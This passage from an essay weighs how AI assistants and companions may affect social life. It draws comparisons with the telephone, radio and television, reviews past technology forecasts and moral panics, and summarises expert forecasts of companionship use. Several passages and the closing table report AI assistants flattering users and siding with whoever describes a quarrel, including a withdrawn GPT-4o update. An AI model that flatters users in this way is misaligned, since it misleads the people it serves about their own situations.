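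Some of these conversations replace nothing, though. In the same survey, 39 percent had told AI things they would not tell other people. One woman wrote to ChatGPT about arguments with her boyfriend over sex, saying, "I never vent to my friends about this". Without a chatbot she might have told nobody. Another respondent had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, which may have led to more contact. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent chose friends and family, 11 percent chose AI and 27 percent valued both about equally. People who talk to an AI companion for hours, however, use it more like television.

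It is also risky to choose a comparison before people have settled on how they will use a technology. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes a telephone newspaper, founded by Theodore Puskas in Hungary in 1893, that carried news, stock prices, reports from Parliament and evening concerts to more than six thousand subscribers. An observer there could reasonably have classed the telephone as entertainment, and would have been wrong once radio took over that role. Long afterwards, Americans could still dial a joke, a poem or a prayer, and for a time New Yorkers could call Dial a Shoulder for sympathy. Assistants may likewise settle into a main use that is still marginal today. If agents become the usual way to arrange dinners and visits, the telephone will be a better comparison than it is now.

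### The record of earlier forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed old forecasts in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) to learn which had been good and why. According to Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, asking what the telephone could do and who would pay for it. Most forecasters had done little market analysis.

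In the predictions Pool collected, people expected the telephone to spread democracy, bring world peace, reduce loneliness, help criminals, help the police, move people out of cities and ruin the art of writing. Many of these are too vague to score. The telephone plainly helped both criminals and the police, for example. Journalists and reformers predicted that it would defeat crime, but telephone builders and policing experts did not.

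The fears were just as sweeping. Smithsonian magazine quotes a London writer who warned in 1897 that people would soon be "transparent heaps of jelly" to each other, and a British newspaper that complained in 1899 of a "feverishness" harmful to domestic happiness. Fischer concludes that neither the gloomy nor the utopian views came true. Martens and colleagues similarly conclude that the way people adopt household technology usually makes its effects more moderate than either side claimed.

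Technologies tend to be easier to predict than their social effects. In 1891 John J. Carty, an engineer who became chief engineer of AT&T, correctly saw telephony without wires as an interesting possibility. But his 1907 prediction that a world telephone system would give all peoples a common language and join them in one brotherhood did not come true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found the same pattern in a large set of American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Experts were no better than other people at making predictions in their own field. Predictions that nothing would change were no more accurate than predictions of change.

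Communication technology itself is easier to predict. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* checks 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* describes a 1982 report on teletext and videotex, early systems for sending text to screens at home. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees that forecasters are usually too optimistic but notes that they underestimated mobile telephones.

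Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet printed from 1993 to 1995, mostly in the *New York Times* and *Wired* magazine. Many were about how public access to information would affect democracy, business and international relations. The study sorted the predictions by theme but did not score them, so it shows what people were thinking about, not how often they were right. It also cites an experiment in which high-school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting which technologies would succeed.

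This record gives little reason to trust forecasts about AI and social life, which are forecasts of effects. But most of the old forecasters were guessing about effects that nobody had yet measured, whereas forecasters of AI's effects can use randomised trials, although the trials are short. They can also use Pool's test. The forecast that people will have private accounts passes the test because such accounts are easy to provide and companies can sell more of them. The forecast that AI assistants will continue to flatter users also passes, because customers like flattery. The test gives little help with loneliness, because no company's revenue depends directly on whether its users become less lonely.

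The effects of earlier technologies are themselves uncertain. Pool, quoted in American Heritage, said that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. The telephone spread in the same decades as the car, so it is hard to separate their effects on visiting. Television is the exception, because geography and licensing delays created natural experiments.

### What past false alarms prove

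In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied, aged 6 to 16, were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She wrote that many of them took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben begins with this case and points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays. If the fear of radio was mistaken, current fears about AI companions may be too.

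Orben describes a cycle with four stages. First, people become worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians then gain attention by taking up the worry, and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start again with the same basic questions because they have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can give useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. One reason it moves may be personal experience. *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, by Protzko and Schooler, investigates why each generation's suspicion shifts to new influences on the young, and makes no claim about whether those influences are harmful.

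If people raise an alarm about nearly every new technology, an alarm about any one of them is almost no evidence of harm. Suppose that three in ten new household technologies seriously harm social life and that people are alarmed by all ten. Hearing an alarm about one of them leaves the chance that it is harmful at three in ten. Past false alarms are therefore a good reason to ignore how worried people are about AI, but they do not show that AI is harmless. Judging that would require knowing how many of the earlier technologies did harm.

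Some of the alarms about earlier technologies were more justified than they now seem. Critics of television focused on violence, but the best evidence of harm concerns clubs, village meetings and trust, which got less attention. Nobody ran a trial of radio drama in 1941, so the belief that Preston was wrong rests mainly on the fact that those children grew up and the worry faded. But the worry could also have faded because people got used to the change, since adults who have never known evenings without broadcasting cannot miss them.

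People who were alarmed may also have prevented the harm they feared. Telephone companies and states punished swearing on the line, so the early complaints may have been justified even though telephone manners were civil in the 1920s. This explanation fits television less well. Few of the parents Steiner surveyed had any rule against violent programmes, so parental caution cannot explain why most children came to no obvious harm. Taking action did not always help, either. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency in 1954 and helped bring about laws restricting them, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

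The same difficulty will arise with AI. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained. A historian who looks only at later versions might conclude that the fear of flattery was exaggerated. A fair test would compare places that acted with similar places that did not. State laws on companion chatbots allow this comparison, unless companies apply New York's and California's rules nationwide for simplicity.

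Research on AI has also built on earlier work somewhat more than Orben's cycle suggests. Kraut worked on the internet studies of the 1990s and on the 2026 experiment with ChatGPT users, which borrowed its design from experiments on social media. However, according to the University of Cambridge, Orben and another researcher argue in a later *Science* article that studies of digital harms, including those of AI, are stuck in a "failing cycle" too slow to hold companies to account.

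### What expert panels expect

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey that asks AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for numerical forecasts. Members of the public and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also take part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's estimates of the share of American adults who would say they used AI for companionship at least once a day. The baseline was 6 percent, from a July 2025 poll.

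The median expert expected 10 percent by the end of 2027, 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. The middle half of the experts expected 11 to 25 percent by 2030 and 16 to 40 percent by 2040, and a tenth expected more than 60 percent by 2040. The median member of the public expected 20 percent by 2040.

Forecasters who gave high estimates cited widespread loneliness and better technology, and expected teenagers to carry the habit into adulthood. One compared AI companions with Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Forecasters who gave low estimates thought most people would find AI companionship unfulfilling, or expected stigma and regulation to limit it. One reasoned that it would level off at about a quarter of American adults, similar to the share who go to therapy. The Facebook comparison is weak because Facebook became more useful as friends joined, whereas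 an AI companion does not become more useful when a neighbour gets one.

The starting figure is also uncertain, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 4 percent of adults used chatbots for companionship. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 27 percent of adult internet users had social or emotional dealings with AI, and 36 percent of those people used chatbots daily for any purpose. This puts a rough upper limit of 10 percent on the share of adult internet users who were talking to AI for company every day in May 2026. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are plausible if pollsters keep a broad definition of companionship, but look too high if they adopt Pew's.

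In the spring of 2026 the panel answered a broader question about relationships. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51 percent of superforecasters. Experts were more optimistic about problem solving, with 73 percent expecting AI to make people better at it. The percentages for relationships don't measure how large a decline people expected.

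Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a third survey, from June and July 2026. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to be about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances. They noted that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. It would probably not reflect a modest loss of everyday contact either.

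The same survey asked experts how much American chatbot users would want, on average, to go without AI for a month, and the median answer was about 450 dollars. Participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues accepted 40 dollars a week, or about 170 dollars a month. A minority of heavy users probably raises the average a great deal, and most of them would not take part in an experiment for 170 dollars a month.

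The panel's experts have raised their estimates of AI's overall impact since 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question in spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with a "technology of the century", such as electricity, by 2040 had grown from 38 to 53 percent. This increase does not mean that the forecasts of companionship are too low, because overall impact depends largely on what AI can do, while companionship depends more on what people want. Wise's results suggest that experts have no special skill in predicting what people want.

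### Forecasts that could fail

Each forecast below applies only if its opening condition holds. The forecast about solitary use is the safest because history, experiments and companies' interests all support it. The forecast about manners is the least certain because it relies most on the telephone, which spread slowly.

| Forecast | Historical basis | AI evidence for | AI evidence against | What would refute it |
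|---|---|---|---|---|
| If accounts stay personal, most conversation with AI at home will be solitary through 2030 | Portable radios, second televisions and two-person telephone calls | Chatbot memory suits one user; parents are often unaware of children's use | Families play and argue with a kitchen speaker together | Diary studies in which other people join in most uses at home |
| If assistants keep answering questions that people once asked each other, regular users will have slightly less everyday contact | Television reduced group activities in Java and in Notel, the Canadian town | People who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more often | The effect is small and self-reported; HomeNet's early harm faded | Whole offices or families give up assistants for several months and gain no contact |
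| If companions do not lead users to other people, daily use will not reduce average loneliness over a month or more | Radio hosts offered company but could not replace friends; no trial measured the effect | The French trial found more loneliness; Li's students gained nothing from a chatbot | A six-week trial of a wellness companion reduced loneliness | Several large randomised trials of ordinary companions find lasting relief compared with life as usual |
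| If AI use stays private, laws will come before settled manners or household rules | Few parents limited television; telephone manners grew where others could hear | California and New York regulated companion chatbots within three years of ChatGPT | Online communities of users already work out norms of their own | By 2030, most parents and their children separately report the same specific rules for private chatbots |
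| If companies keep rewarding answers that users like, assistants will go on siding with whoever describes a quarrel | Broadcasters and social media feeds chased audiences | Users trusted flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them again | Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions | Leading assistants give consistent verdicts when both sides of real quarrels consult them separately |
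| If an assistant disappears for a month, most users will adapt within two weeks, but a small minority will suffer much longer | Families without television; New Yorkers without telephones in 1975 | Italian programmers recovered within days; some Soulmate users grieved | Personal agents that handle bills and letters may be harder to replace | Most users of such agents still leave important tasks undone after a month |
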